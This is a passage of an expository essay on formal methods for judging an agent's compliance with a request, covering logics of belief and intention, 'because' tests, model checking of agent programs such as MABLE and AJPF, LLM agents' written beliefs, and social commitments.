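### Why the logic cannot express "because"

The word "would" in the English version of line 6 has no counterpart in the formula. The formula is false only if Ben chooses to turn the key without believing that Ann asked, so it is true even if he heard her but locked up out of habit. The adoption rule is also true in that case. Ben has the same belief and makes the same choice as when he acts on her request, and a single model can describe both cases. Since a formula has one truth value at each world of a model, no formula of the logic can reliably distinguish them.

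The truth of a "because" sentence depends on more than the truth of its two parts. Schnieder (2011) gives an example in *A Logic for 'Because'*. John F. Kennedy died because he was shot, but he didn't die because Chernobyl exploded, even though both events happened.

Looking at more worlds doesn't fully solve the problem. "It is true that grass is green" holds because grass is green, and not the other way round. But the two statements are true in exactly the same worlds, so the operators in Longin and Nguyen's logic can't distinguish them. Choice has the same limitation. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) gives the example of a monarch who always spends tax money on ceremonies. A citizen can intend to pay her taxes without intending that they fund ceremonies, even though she knows that neither happens without the other.

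Schnieder's rules for "because" cover noncausal explanations. One of them lets the observer infer from "the door is locked" that "the door is locked or the light is on" is true because the door is locked, which doesn't help to explain Ben's choice. Schnieder also sets aside sentences such as "She must like Ann a lot, because she typed Ann's script for her", where "because" introduces evidence. The backward derivation supports a sentence of that sort, "Ben must have thought Ann had asked, because he turned the key". The observer wants to conclude instead that Ben turned the key because he thought Ann had asked.

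### Tests for the missing "because"

Raidl and Rott (2023), in *Towards a logic for ‘because’*, propose a test based on whether one thing makes a difference to another. Let $W$ be the set of all worlds and $[A]$ the set where $A$ is true, and let $\sigma$ pick out the worlds closest to the actual one from any set. Then "$C$ because $A$" requires

$$\sigma(W)\subseteq[A]\cap[C],\qquad \sigma([A])\subseteq[C],\qquad \sigma([\neg A])\not\subseteq[C].$$

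For Ben, $A$ is that he believes Ann asked and $C$ is that he turns the key. The test has three conditions. First, $A$ and $C$ must both be true. Second, he must turn the key in the closest worlds where he believes she asked. Third, he must leave it alone in at least one of the closest worlds where he doesn't believe she asked. In Raidl and Rott's basic semantics, the second condition follows from the first, so only the third adds anything to the truth of $A$ and $C$. Raidl and Rott apply the test only to sentences without belief operators, so the observer would have to treat "Ben believes Ann asked" as an atomic sentence.

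The test deals well with requests that change only how or when Ben acts. In one of Raidl and Rott's examples, a letter goes by express because the sender paid an extra fee. It would be odd to say the letter will be delivered because of the fee, since it would have arrived anyway. Similarly, Ann's request may be why Ben locks the door *at four* without being why he locks it at all.

They also allow a second reading, in which $\sigma$ picks the worlds that someone finds most plausible. The observer could use this reading without knowing what Ben would have done, but the verdict would then depend partly on the observer's opinion of Ben.

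The test fails when another cause would have led to the same action. If Cara was about to ask Ben too, he would have locked the door even without Ann's request, although Ann's request is why he did.

Another approach is to trace the history of what happened. The situation calculus is a logic of action in which each situation corresponds to a sequence of actions. Batusov and Soutchanski used it to find "achievement causes", which are roughly the actions in the sequence that brought about the effect. Khan and Soutchanski, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes*, point out that this method doesn't use counterfactuals to find causes. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) extends such causal reasoning to goals, so that Ann's request can be the cause of Ben's intention and thereby explain what he did. Cara was about to speak, but that doesn't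 matter because she hadn't spoken when Ben formed the intention.

Here is how the tests come out in four cases:

| Case | Line 6 | Difference-making | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben had no plan to lock up until Ann asked | true | passes | passes |
| He heard her, but already meant to lock up and would have done | true | fails | fails |
| Ann's request moved him, but Cara was about to ask | true | fails | passes |
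| He already meant to lock up, but might have forgotten without Ann's reminder | true | passes | fails |

The simple history test fails in the last case, because Ann's request sustained Ben's intention but didn't create it. The observer might do best to accept either test as evidence for "because". It may be possible to combine them, since *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) defines a counterfactual notion of cause that extends to achievement causes, though it leaves knowledge for future work. Both tests still require information about Ben that isn't in the trace. For the difference-making test, the observer must know what he would have done without the request, and for the history test, when he formed his intention. The 2022 framework also builds in the adoption rule by assuming that agents always adopt requests.

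In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) test an agent's aims by changing what its alternatives would achieve. Roughly, Ben turned the key to get the door locked if staying in his chair would have been just as good for him had the door been guaranteed to end up locked anyway. This test separates grade 4 from the coat story, in which he would have turned the key even with that guarantee.

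The refined definition allows for several aims at once by taking the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. Suppose Ben wants to please Ann and to protect the equipment, and either would be reason enough to lock up. If only one were guaranteed, he would still have a reason to lock up, so both belong to the set. The difference-making test would miss his wish to please Ann, since he would have locked up for the equipment alone. But wanting to please Ann isn't quite the same as acting because she asked, as he might have locked up to please her without any request.

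If Ben were a program, the observer might be able to read the explanation from its design. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) builds explanations from a record of the program's actions and a tree that breaks its goals into steps and alternatives. An explanation lists the beliefs that made an option available or ruled others out, along with the program's desires and preferences. In the paper's example, someone goes to the shop for coffee because Ann isn't in her office, which makes office coffee unavailable. A belief that Ann had asked would appear in the explanation if the program needed that belief to reach the branch where it turns the key.

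### Adding a deadline

Do refers only to the next step, so if Ann asks Ben at five to lock the door by six, the adoption rule in the first derivation makes him choose to turn the key at once.

Longin and Nguyen can define "at the next moment", $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$, as "some agent is about to do something after which $\varphi$ is true". (Their printed definition has $\top$ where it needs $\varphi$, which would make $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ true whatever $\varphi$ was.) Repeating $\mathsf{X}$ can express "three steps from now", but "by six" leaves the moment open. For that the observer needs to add the until operator and change the adoption rule to

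$$\mathsf{Bel}\,asked\to\mathsf{Choice}\,(\neg six\ \,\mathsf{U}\,\ \mathsf{Do}\,locked),$$

where *six* becomes true when the clock strikes. Ben now has the goal of turning the key and locking the door at some moment no later than six.

IntAct1 doesn't apply to this goal, because it covers only a choice to act immediately. At twenty past five Ben can have the goal and go on reading. The observer can derive an action only at the last possible moment, with two further premises about a Ben who hasn't yet locked up:

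1. He still has the goal at six.
2. It is six in every world that fits his choices.

An until formula with a false left side is true only if its right side is true now. So in all the worlds that fit Ben's choices, he is about to turn the key and lock the door. This gives $\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,locked$, and the first derivation continues from there.

The first premise requires Ben to keep his intention, and whether he does depends on his type of commitment. The second requires him to keep track of time. If his watch is slow, he can miss the deadline even if he always intended to meet it. Without a deadline, the goal would be $\Diamond\,\mathsf{Do}\,locked$, and he could put off locking the door forever without giving up the goal.

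Longin and Nguyen's soundness and completeness theorem covers their original language, so a logic with the until operator would need its own.

### A published proof about a conversation

Computer scientists have used similar methods to prove results about whole exchanges of messages. *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol* (Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, 2004) studies a common way for software agents to allocate work. A manager calls for proposals, and contractors either propose to do the task or refuse. The manager accepts some proposals and rejects others, and the chosen contractors later report success or failure.

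They combine belief and intention with dynamic logic, in which $[\gamma]A$ means that $A$ holds after process $\gamma$, much like After. The formula $done(i.\gamma)$ means that agent $i$ has performed $\gamma$. If Ben is a contractor and Ann the manager, his proposal to turn the key has the content

$$\mathsf{B}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{I}_{\text{Ann}}\,done(\text{Ben}.turn)\to\mathsf{I}_{\text{Ben}}\,done(\text{Ben}.turn).$$

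This is an adoption rule, meaning that Ben intends to turn the key if he believes Ann intends him to. Ben has announced the rule, so the observer no longer has to guess it. If he is sincere, he believes the rule. When Ann's acceptance arrives, he believes that she intends him to turn the key, and he believes that he believes this. By axiom K, he therefore believes that he intends to turn the key. These agents are always right about their own intentions, so he does intend to turn it.

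The 2004 paper proves three theorems about the protocol:

- After a call for proposals, every complete path through the protocol ends in a closed state, such as "refused" or "cancelled".
- It ends with the manager and a contractor sharing a belief that the task was done or that it wasn't, or with the whole group believing it wasn't.
- At each public or shared stage, there is something that everyone involved believes and nobody disbelieves.

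The proofs assume that every message arrives, that senders are sincere and receivers trust them, and that agents reply when asked to do something, even if only to refuse. Much of the termination result depends on these assumptions. The proof shows that each step can follow the one before. The theorem covers only complete paths, so a conversation that stalled halfway would not contradict it.

The theorems don't prove that a contractor does the work. The axioms include no counterpart to IntAct1, and a run still terminates if every chosen contractor reports failure. A shared belief that the door is locked could also be false if Ben honestly reports success after the bolt has slipped.

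The assumptions about intention also changed. Under the 2004 axioms, an agent that intends something also intends to intend it. *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics*, published by the same three researchers in 2005, has an axiom that rules this out. Together, the two axioms imply that no agent intends anything. The termination theorem has much the same proof in both papers, which suggests that it depends very little on either axiom. But such axioms are still open to revision, which matters to an observer who relies on assumptions about "all agents".

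Paurobally and colleagues call their use of $done$ a "hack", because it avoids expressing time or causation in detail. One of their 2005 axioms is that agents don't intend what they believe is already true. If $done$ means "has done at some time" and Ben remembers turning the key yesterday, he can't intend to turn it tonight. The observer can avoid this by giving each evening's turn its own name, which the notation allows. Expressing deadlines and "because" would still require extending the logic.

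Message delivery is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. *Ensuring consistency on the joint beliefs of interacting agents*, by the same researchers, describes how lost or delayed messages can leave some agents believing they have an agreement while others think they are still bargaining. If Ann's acceptance never reaches Ben, she may believe that he intends to lock the door while he is still waiting for her answer. Their 2005 paper has an axiom connecting the sender's intention to send a message with the receiver's belief that it was sent. They suggest it could be verified in a logic grounded in the states of a machine.

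## Checking beliefs and intentions in a program

Suppose Ben is a program that controls the laboratory's lock and receives Ann's requests as messages. The observer may be able to read his code, which nobody can do with a person, but still has to decide which variables and instructions amount to believing that Ann asked or intending to lock the door.

### The conformance problem

Computer scientists faced this question when they tried to check whether programs send honest messages. Under FIPA's standard, for example, a program may inform another of something only if it believes that thing is true. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) describes the *conformance problem*, which is to decide whether a given program obeys the rules of a given message language whenever it sends a message. It is easy to check that the messages have the right form, but hard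 to check rules about the sender's attitudes.

In principle, checking compliance is ordinary program verification. The rule that senders believe what they say is a specification, and one tries to prove that the program meets it. But Wooldridge pointed out in 1998 that nobody knew how to attribute the kind of beliefs and intentions FIPA uses to a program. If Ben has a variable called *door* with the value 1, the standard gives no way to tell whether he believes that the door is locked.

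According to a summary of Wooldridge's 1998 paper, *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, FIPA and an older message language, KQML, state their honesty rules in logics so expressive that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program obeys them. The summary also describes two message languages Wooldridge constructed for which an algorithm can decide this. One uses propositional logic, and the other uses a logic of knowledge defined by the program's own states. For both languages the problem is co-NP-complete. Roughly, if a program breaks a rule, there is evidence of this that a computer can check quickly, but no known method can always confirm quickly that a program never breaks one.

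### Knowledge defined by a program's states

In 1999, Wooldridge replaced belief with a kind of knowledge that any program can have. A program's *local state* consists of the line it has reached and the values of its variables. As with the trains in the tunnel, program $i$ knows $\varphi$, written $\mathsf{K}_i\,\varphi$, if $\varphi$ is true at every moment it can't distinguish from the present one, meaning every moment at which its local state is the same. The arrows follow from the code, so the observer no longer has to guess them. This kind of definition is called a *grounded semantics*.

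Wooldridge's message language has four kinds of message, each with a rule for the sender:

| Message from $i$ to $j$ | What $i$ must know |
|---|---|
| inform $j$ that $\varphi$ | that $\varphi$ is true |
| ask $j$ whether $\varphi$ | neither that $\varphi$ is true nor that it is false |
| commit to doing $\alpha$ before $\varphi$ | that it will do $\alpha$ before $\varphi$ becomes true |
| refrain from $\alpha$ until $\varphi$ | that it won't do $\alpha$ until $\varphi$ becomes true |

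His example is an eight-line program with one variable, $x$. The last column shows the value of $x$ each time the program reaches that line.

| Line | Instruction | $x$ on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Set $x$ to 5 | any |
| 1 | If $x=5$, jump to line 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Inform $j$ that $x\neq5$ | never reached |
| 3 | Promise $j$ to refrain from sending "$x>6$" until $x=7$ | 5 |
| 4 | If $x>6$, jump to line 7 | 5, then 6, then 7 |
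| 5 | Add 1 to $x$ | 5, then 6 |
| 6 | Jump to line 4 | 6, then 7 |
| 7 | Inform $j$ that $x>6$ | 7 |

The message on line 7 satisfies the rule for informing. The program's local state includes the value of $x$, so $x$ is 7 at every moment the program can't distinguish from the current one. The program therefore knows that $x$ is 7, and so that $x$ is greater than 6.

The promise on line 3 also satisfies its rule. Only line 7 sends the forbidden message, and the program reaches that line only once $x$ is above 6. Since $x$ increases from 5 in steps of 1, it must be 7 by then. The program's state at line 3 already determines all this, so the program knows it will keep the promise. Line 2 never runs, but if $x$ had not been 5, line 2's message would have been true and the program would have known it.

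If line 4 tested for $x>5$ instead, the program would reach line 7 when $x$ was 6. It would then break both rules by sending a false message and sending it too early.

The proof must also assume that the receiver, $j$, eventually takes the message. A sender in this language waits until that happens, so otherwise the program would never get past line 3.

None of the four messages is a request, but Ben could use *commit* to promise Ann that he will turn the key before six. Wooldridge comments that the sender of such a promise need never act if the deadline never comes. His formula is stricter than that:

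$$\mathsf{do}_i(commit_{i,j}(\alpha,\varphi)) \to \mathsf{K}_i\,\neg\big(\neg\mathsf{do}_i(\alpha)\ \mathsf{W}\ \varphi\big).$$

$\mathsf{W}$ is a version of "until" that allows $\varphi$ never to become true. The part in large brackets is therefore true if Ben never turns the key and six o'clock never comes. The rule requires Ben to know that this part is false, so he has to know that he will turn the key.

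The example program's messages are all about its own variable, but Ben's would be about a door. If a sensor sets his variable *door* to 1, he knows that the variable is 1. He knows that the door is locked only if it is locked at every moment when he is in that state, so his sensor must never be wrong in that state. If the bolt slips, the sensor misses it, and Ben tells Ann that the door is locked, he breaks Wooldridge's rule, though under FIPA's rule he would have made an honest mistake.

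The definition also attributes knowledge too readily, because each of Wooldridge's models contains a single run of the system and the definition covers only moments within that run. Suppose Ben asks Ann whether the door is locked, at a line of his program that he reaches only once, and the door is locked the whole time he is there. The door is then locked at every moment when he is in that state, so by the definition he already knows that it is locked, and he breaks the rule about asking. Comparing states across all possible runs, as Lomuscio and Penczek do with their trains, avoids this problem.

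### Programs with stored beliefs and intentions

Wooldridge's definition covers knowledge, but not false beliefs or intentions. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues note in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* that such attitudes generally can't be attributed to programs. One way around this is to write the program in a language that has beliefs and intentions built in.

*Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) presents MABLE, a language of this sort. MABLE resembles the programming language C, but each agent also has sets of facts that represent its beliefs, desires and intentions. These sets can be nested. To check whether Ben believes that Ann believes the door is locked, MABLE searches for *locked* in the set that represents Ann's beliefs inside Ben's belief set.

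These beliefs can be false. When an agent observes a variable, its belief about that variable becomes correct, but if another agent then changes the variable, the first agent keeps its old belief until it observes the variable again. So if Ben sees that the door is locked and the porter then unlocks it, Ben still believes it is locked, and he is in the same position as when he wanted his coat.

MABLE translates the program and a claim about it into the input language of an existing model checker called Spin, which searches every possible run for a counterexample. In one test, two agents each had three beliefs and could send any one of them to the other. Spin confirmed that whenever the first agent is about to send "$a$ equals 10", it believes that $a$ equals 10. Wooldridge and colleagues then deleted the line that gave the agent this belief and let agents send messages without checking whether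 they believed them, which made the claim false.

The test covers only part of FIPA's rule for informing, which also requires that the sender not believe the receiver already has a view on the matter.

Their larger example is a version of the Contract Net Protocol, with a manager and two bidders in about 250 lines of code. They report verifying that someone is eventually awarded the task and that someone eventually does it for a different reward from the one advertised, with each verification taking about six minutes on a 500 MHz PC.

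However, their formulas don't match these descriptions. In the printed code, both bidders can refuse the task as too heavy. Nobody is then awarded the task, so the first formula should be false. The second formula only compares the advertised reward, 5, with a variable that the code initially sets to 65,535, so it is true even if nobody does the task. Model checking can't establish whether a formula expresses what its author meant, so the observer has to check that separately.

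*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presents a more general tool called AJPF. It extends Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs a Java program through all its possible executions. AJPF can check programs in several agent languages, as long as each has an interpreter written in Java.

Their examples use Gwendolen, a language that Dennis and Farwer describe in *Gwendolen* as a means of testing these tools. A Gwendolen program has beliefs, goals and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard specifying what the agent must or must not believe for the plan to apply, and a list of things to do. For example, gaining the belief *asked* might trigger Ben's plan to turn the key, provided he doesn't believe the door is locked.

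AJPF gives each attitude a definition in terms of the running program:

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{B}(\text{Ben}, locked)$ | *locked* follows from Ben's stored beliefs, by the rules of his programming language |
| $\mathsf{G}(\text{Ben}, locked)$ | *locked* is one of his goals |
| $\mathsf{I}(\text{Ben}, locked)$ | *locked* is one of his goals and he has selected a plan for it |
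| $\mathsf{A}(\text{Ben}, turn)$ | the last action that changed the environment was Ben turning the key |
| $\mathsf{P}(locked)$ | the door is locked in the simulated environment |

Unlike MABLE, AJPF can't check beliefs about other agents' attitudes, such as Ben's belief that Ann wants the door locked. But the observer can do without these if Ben stores *asked* as a plain fact. The following formula means that Ben never turns the key without believing that Ann asked, assuming he doesn't discard the belief as he turns it:

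$$\Box\big(\mathsf{A}(\text{Ben}, turn)\to\mathsf{B}(\text{Ben}, asked)\big).$$

When Ben was a person, the observer had to assume something like this to infer his reason from the turn of the key. If Ben is a program, AJPF can check it in every execution. But the environment must include runs in which Ann doesn't ask. Otherwise, a Ben who registers her request but would lock up at six regardless would also pass.

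### How much the checkers can handle

Dennis and colleagues tried AJPF on three kinds of example. In a simple Contract Net with three bidders and one task, they checked six properties, including that an agent with the goal of doing the task eventually acts on it. The searches covered between 79 and 294 states. In a set of auctions, they checked that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. Some auctions let bidders combine their money, so agents with 100 and 150 could together beat one with 200.

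The third example had two robots clearing rubbish from a 5 by 5 grid. One finds the rubbish and carries it to the other, which burns it. Researchers had already checked a version of this program by translating it for Spin and for Java PathFinder, so Dennis and colleagues could compare the results for the same property:

| Checker | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| Java PathFinder, earlier version | 236,946 | 18 hours |
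| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF explored far fewer states than Spin and took about 500 times as long. Each step of the agent's reasoning involves a large number of Java instructions, and the checker has to process them all. (Java PathFinder itself had changed between the two studies, so its two times aren't strictly comparable.)

Adding agents made the problem much worse because the number of states grew exponentially. Model checkers other than AJPF have this problem too. Model checking is fast only relative to the size of the model. *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs* reports that, for a standard temporal logic, it is PSPACE-complete when the model is given as several programs running side by side. PSPACE-complete problems are widely believed to have no polynomial-time solution. Two programs with 100 states each can have 10,000 combined states, and a third program of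 the same size can bring the total to a million.

These times come from old hardware and software, but they suggest that an observer could fully check a lock controller that has only a few plans, and that a building full of such controllers would need a different approach.

### Checking what the program decides

Even a complete search covers only the simulated environment, which may leave out real failures such as a stuck door or a broken sensor. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that verification should therefore cover what a program decides given its beliefs, with the effects of those decisions analysed separately.

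They give several reasons. Nobody can exhaustively verify the real world, and any guarantee about it depends on assumptions that are easy to hide in a model. Many of these programs also replace a human operator, and people want to know whether the program would make the same decisions as the operator, given the same information. Engineers may already trust the motors and control systems that carry out those decisions.

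For safety, this changes the formula from $\Box\neg bad$, "nothing bad ever happens", to $\Box\mathsf{B}\,\neg bad$. The new formula requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, which is stronger than Dennis and colleagues' reading, "the agent never believes that something bad happens". If Ben has no information about whether anyone is still inside the laboratory, he satisfies their reading, because he doesn't believe that he is locking someone in. But he fails the formula, which is the better rule for a lock, because it requires him to believe that he *isn't* locking someone in.

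Their simplest example is a robot that searches a 3 by 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. Whenever the robot consults its sensors, the model checker tries both possibilities, that it sees a person and that it doesn't. This makes almost no assumptions about the world. They verified two properties of the robot:

1. If it believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
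2. If it never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been to every square.

Neither property implies that the robot finds anyone. To prove that it does, they added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the same square as one, it is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. With these, an automatic theorem prover derived that the robot eventually finds the person. The proof fails if the person can move, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

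A second robot lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues proved that once this robot believes there is a person at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. They couldn't prove that it eventually believes the person is free, because its sensors might never report that the rubble is clear. With further assumptions, for example that messages between the robots always arrive, they also proved results about the two robots working together.

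The corresponding property for Ben is that whenever he believes Ann has asked, he eventually either intends to lock the door or believes it is locked. He can satisfy this even if the bolt slips every time. An honest but failed attempt does not count towards any of the five grades of compliance, so an observer who cares about Ben's willingness should check this property too.

### Whether a stored belief is a belief

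One objection is that calling a set of facts "beliefs" doesn't make them beliefs. *Formalisms for Multi Agent Systems* makes a related criticism of Yoav Shoham's work on agent-oriented programming. His logic and his programming language use the same symbols, but the link between them is only informal and intuitive. MABLE and AJPF avoid this problem by defining exactly when a formula about belief is true of a program, though that definition may still not capture belief.

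This can be a serious problem for the MABLE test of honesty. If agents may send messages without checking their beliefs, the first agent picks its message by choosing 1, 2 or 3, without consulting them. Deleting the line that stores the belief doesn't change the agent's messages, but it changes the verdict from honest to dishonest. A programmer could make any such program pass by adding a line that stores, as a belief, whatever the program is going to send.

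The rescue robots have a milder version of the problem. The searching robot adds the belief that it is in a new square just *before* it sends the command to move there. So when the model checker confirms that the robot will believe it has been to every square, this shows only that the robot works through its list of squares. After the lifting robot performs the lifting action, it stores the belief that it has the person, whether or not the lift worked. Similarly, if Ben's program stored *locked* after every turn of the key, he would believe the door was locked even if the bolt had slipped.

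Still, these stored facts affect what the robots do, because the guards in their plans refer to them. Much of what people mean by a belief is that it responds to evidence and affects what the person does, and an observer can check both in a program. In AJPF, $\Box(\mathsf{P}(locked)\to\Diamond\mathsf{B}(\text{Ben}, locked))$ tests whether Ben eventually notices when the door is locked, and the guards in his plans show how noticing changes what he does. A stored fact that passes both tests seems good enough for judging compliance, but one that fails them, like the belief in the MABLE example, should be ignored even if the programmer called it a belief.

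The observer also can't assume that stored beliefs obey the axioms of the logic. MABLE checks whether a particular fact is in an agent's set of beliefs so, as described, the set could contain "$a$ equals 10" but not "$a$ is greater than 6". This is more realistic than an agent that believes every consequence of its beliefs. But a proof that uses axiom K might then not apply to the program, so the observer would have to check its conclusion directly.

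Sometimes the important step happens before a belief is added to the set. Dennis and colleagues also studied software that controls satellites, in which a separate component turns measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into beliefs, such as "a thruster is broken". They verified the part that reasons with the beliefs but not this translation. If Ben's sensor reports how far the bolt has moved, someone has to choose the distance that counts as *locked*. A bad choice would make his beliefs wrong, but any proof about his decisions would still hold.

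### Language models that write down their beliefs

A language model can write down beliefs, although it has no labelled set of them to inspect. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three language-model agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some versions of the experiment, each agent also wrote a private account of its beliefs about the situation.

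The system translates this account into an answer-set program, a collection of facts and rules that software called Clingo can check for contradictions. Suppose Ben wrote that he was in the corridor holding the only key, and also that the key was inside the laboratory. Given a rule that a thing can't be in two places, Clingo would report a contradiction. The system would then find a smallest set of conflicting statements, have a language model explain the conflict in ordinary language, and ask Ben to try again. Each agent gets up to three attempts.

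Kostka and Chudziak measured the health of the districts after up to seven turns per agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better when it both wrote down its beliefs and predicted what the other agents would do. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only made predictions, and did worse when it also had to write down its beliefs. GPT-4o did well in every version. The checks prevented some logical errors, but vague statements were hard to translate. All five models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write more consistent accounts. Every version with written beliefs also included the consistency check, so the experiment can't show how much the check contributed.

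Consistency is a weak test for the observer. Ben could write "Ann asked me to lock the door, so I locked it", which is consistent, even if he locked it out of habit. The translation could also lose or change what he meant. And if an agent has to rewrite its beliefs until they pass, the observer may learn more from the final version about what passes than about what led the agent to act. The written beliefs could still influence the action, since they become part of the text the model works from. Testing this would require changing the stated beliefs and seeing whether the action changed, which Kostka and Chudziak didn't do.

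Wooldridge's definition of knowledge applies to language models, since they are programs too. A model's local state would include all the text in its context, and the model would know whatever was true in every situation where it had exactly that text. But it would then count as knowing every logical consequence of the text, including those it could never work out. There would also be far too many possible texts to search.

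A compromise is to use machine learning for some parts of an agent and keep explicit beliefs and intentions for the rest. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) review this work in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. They find the field fragmented, with dozens of new frameworks a year, and sort the frameworks by whether the learned part handles beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They also warn of "eliminativism", a tendency to drop belief and intention from the design because the learned models seem to work without them.

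Whether the observer can still verify Ben's decisions depends on which part of his program is learned. If a neural network looks at the door and decides whether to store *locked*, the observer can still use the method of Dennis and colleagues, because it allows for any combination of perceptions. If a language model chooses the plan, there may be no guard to read, and the observer can no longer prove from the code that Ben turns the key only when he believes Ann asked. The observer then has to judge Ben by his actions or his public commitments.

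## Judging compliance by public commitments

An observer who can't inspect Ben's mind or program can still read his messages with Ann. Suppose Ann asks him to lock the door by six and he answers, "I will." He now has an obligation to her to do so, whatever he believes or intends, and she can complain if he doesn't. Such a publicly recorded obligation of one agent to another is called a *social commitment*.

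Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (2000), proposed defining the meaning of a message by the commitments that go with it. An observer could then judge compliance by keeping a record of who has committed to what, and to whom. This departed from his earlier condition for whole-hearted satisfaction, which depends on what the receiver intends and knows how to do.

### Why Singh avoids beliefs and intentions

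Singh was concerned with open systems, where the agents come from different makers and may serve competing interests. The conformance problem is especially hard there, because the makers may not share their code. He set four criteria for the semantics of a message language:

- **Formal.** A description in plain English fails this one.
- **Declarative.** The semantics should define what messages achieve, not the steps for achieving it. A diagram of permitted steps fails.
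- **Meaningful.** Messages should be more than arbitrary tokens that have to arrive in a certain order.
- **Verifiable.** Someone must be able to determine whether an agent is following the semantics. Singh thinks that definitions based on belief and intention fail here.

*Computational logics and verification techniques of multi-agent commitments* (El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues) gives the example of a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Monday. FIPA's rule for informing requires the merchant to believe this, but if the shipment doesn't arrive, the customer can't check whether the merchant did.

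Singh adds that even knowing exactly how an agent is built isn't enough to determine what it believes. This seems too strong for programs with labelled beliefs, such as those AJPF checks, if everyone accepts AJPF's definition of belief. But an observer also needs the code, and in an open system may have neither the code nor that agreement.

He also objects on philosophical grounds that communication is public and attitudes are private. In an auction, raising your hand counts as a bid whether or not you meant to make one.

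Researchers largely came to accept his view of open systems. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013), Chopra, Artikis and colleagues agreed that the semantics of communication in such systems must rest on social notions, and that FIPA's semantics was unsuitable. Two of the nine, Jones and Artikis, still doubted that commitments alone were enough.

### What Ben takes on when he promises

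Singh writes $\mathsf{C}(x,y,G,p)$ for "$x$ is committed to $y$, within the group $G$, that $p$". The *debtor* $x$ owes the *creditor* $y$ the result $p$. The group supplies the rules and can settle disputes.

Singh adopts the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a speaker makes three claims with each message, and turns each claim into a commitment. Here are the three commitments for Ben's promise, with $G$ left out where it is only the background. $\mathsf{R}$ means "in the future that actually happens", $\mathsf{I}$ means "intends", and $\leadsto$ is a strong form of "if … then".

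| Claim | Formula | Ben answers for … |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | $\mathsf{C}(\text{Ben},\text{Ann},\mathsf{R}\Diamond locked)$ | the door being locked at some point |
| Subjective | $\mathsf{C}(\text{Ben},\text{Ann},\mathsf{I}_{\text{Ben}}\Diamond locked)$ | his intending this |
| Practical | $\mathsf{C}(\text{Ben},G,promise\leadsto\mathsf{R}\Diamond locked)$ | being able to make it happen, having promised |

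Singh still allows attitudes such as intention. Ben publicly vouches that he has the intention he expresses, and Ann may challenge him on it, although Singh accepts that in an open system she can't safely determine whether he is sincere.

Ann's request creates much less, because Ben normally owes her nothing until he accepts. Singh's table lists the first two commitments for a request too, but he explains that Ann only expects Ben to take these on. The exception is a *metacommitment*, a commitment about commitments. If the laboratory's rules already commit Ben to honouring Ann's requests, her request commits him without his acceptance.

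The objective commitment has no deadline, so Ben could put off locking the door forever and no finite record would show a violation. The observer therefore needs a promise with a time limit.

### The life cycle of a commitment

El Menshawy and colleagues list six acts that create or change a commitment.

| Act | Who performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | Ben agrees to lock the door |
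| Discharge | Debtor, when the promised result is true | The door is locked |
| Cancel | Debtor | Ben tells Ann he won't do it after all |
| Release | Creditor | Ann tells Ben not to bother |
| Delegate | Debtor | Ben passes the job to Cara, who now owes Ann |
| Assign | Creditor | Ann passes her claim to Dan, whom Ben now owes |

With these acts and a deadline, the observer can work out the state of Ben's commitment after each event:

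| Time | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | Ann asks Ben to lock the door by six | no commitment yet |
| 5:02 | Ben agrees | active |
| 5:50 | Ben turns the key and the door locks | discharged |
| 6:00 | The deadline passes | still discharged |

If nothing happens at 5:50, the commitment is *violated* at six. If Ben refuses at 5:02, he never has a commitment to violate.

Singh uses metacommitments to restrict cancelling, since Ben could otherwise escape his commitment by cancelling it at 5:59. A metacommitment might, for instance, require him to offer something else instead. The observer therefore needs to know the group's rules as well as the messages.

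If Ben has promised Ann that he will do something, only Ann can release him, so Cara can't free him by telling him that Ann has changed her mind. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests whether agents follow this rule in a staff chat. In the test, an agent has promised somebody an action, and then a message suggests that the action is no longer needed. If the agent asks the person it made the promise to, a scripted reply settles whether the promise still binds.

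For conditional requests, *Tosca* (2017) describes a language called Cupid, which computes the states of commitments from a record of events. Suppose Ben agrees to lock up within fifteen minutes of the last student leaving, provided that happens within three hours. In Cupid's style, with times in minutes:

```
commitment LockUp Ben to Ann
create agree
detach empty[,agree + 180]
discharge locked[,empty + 15]
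```

When the room empties, the commitment is *detached*, which means Ben now has to act. If he doesn't lock the door in time, he violates the commitment. If the students stay longer than three hours, the commitment *expires* and he has done nothing wrong. The record therefore covers the case where Ben correctly does nothing, which none of the five grades covered.

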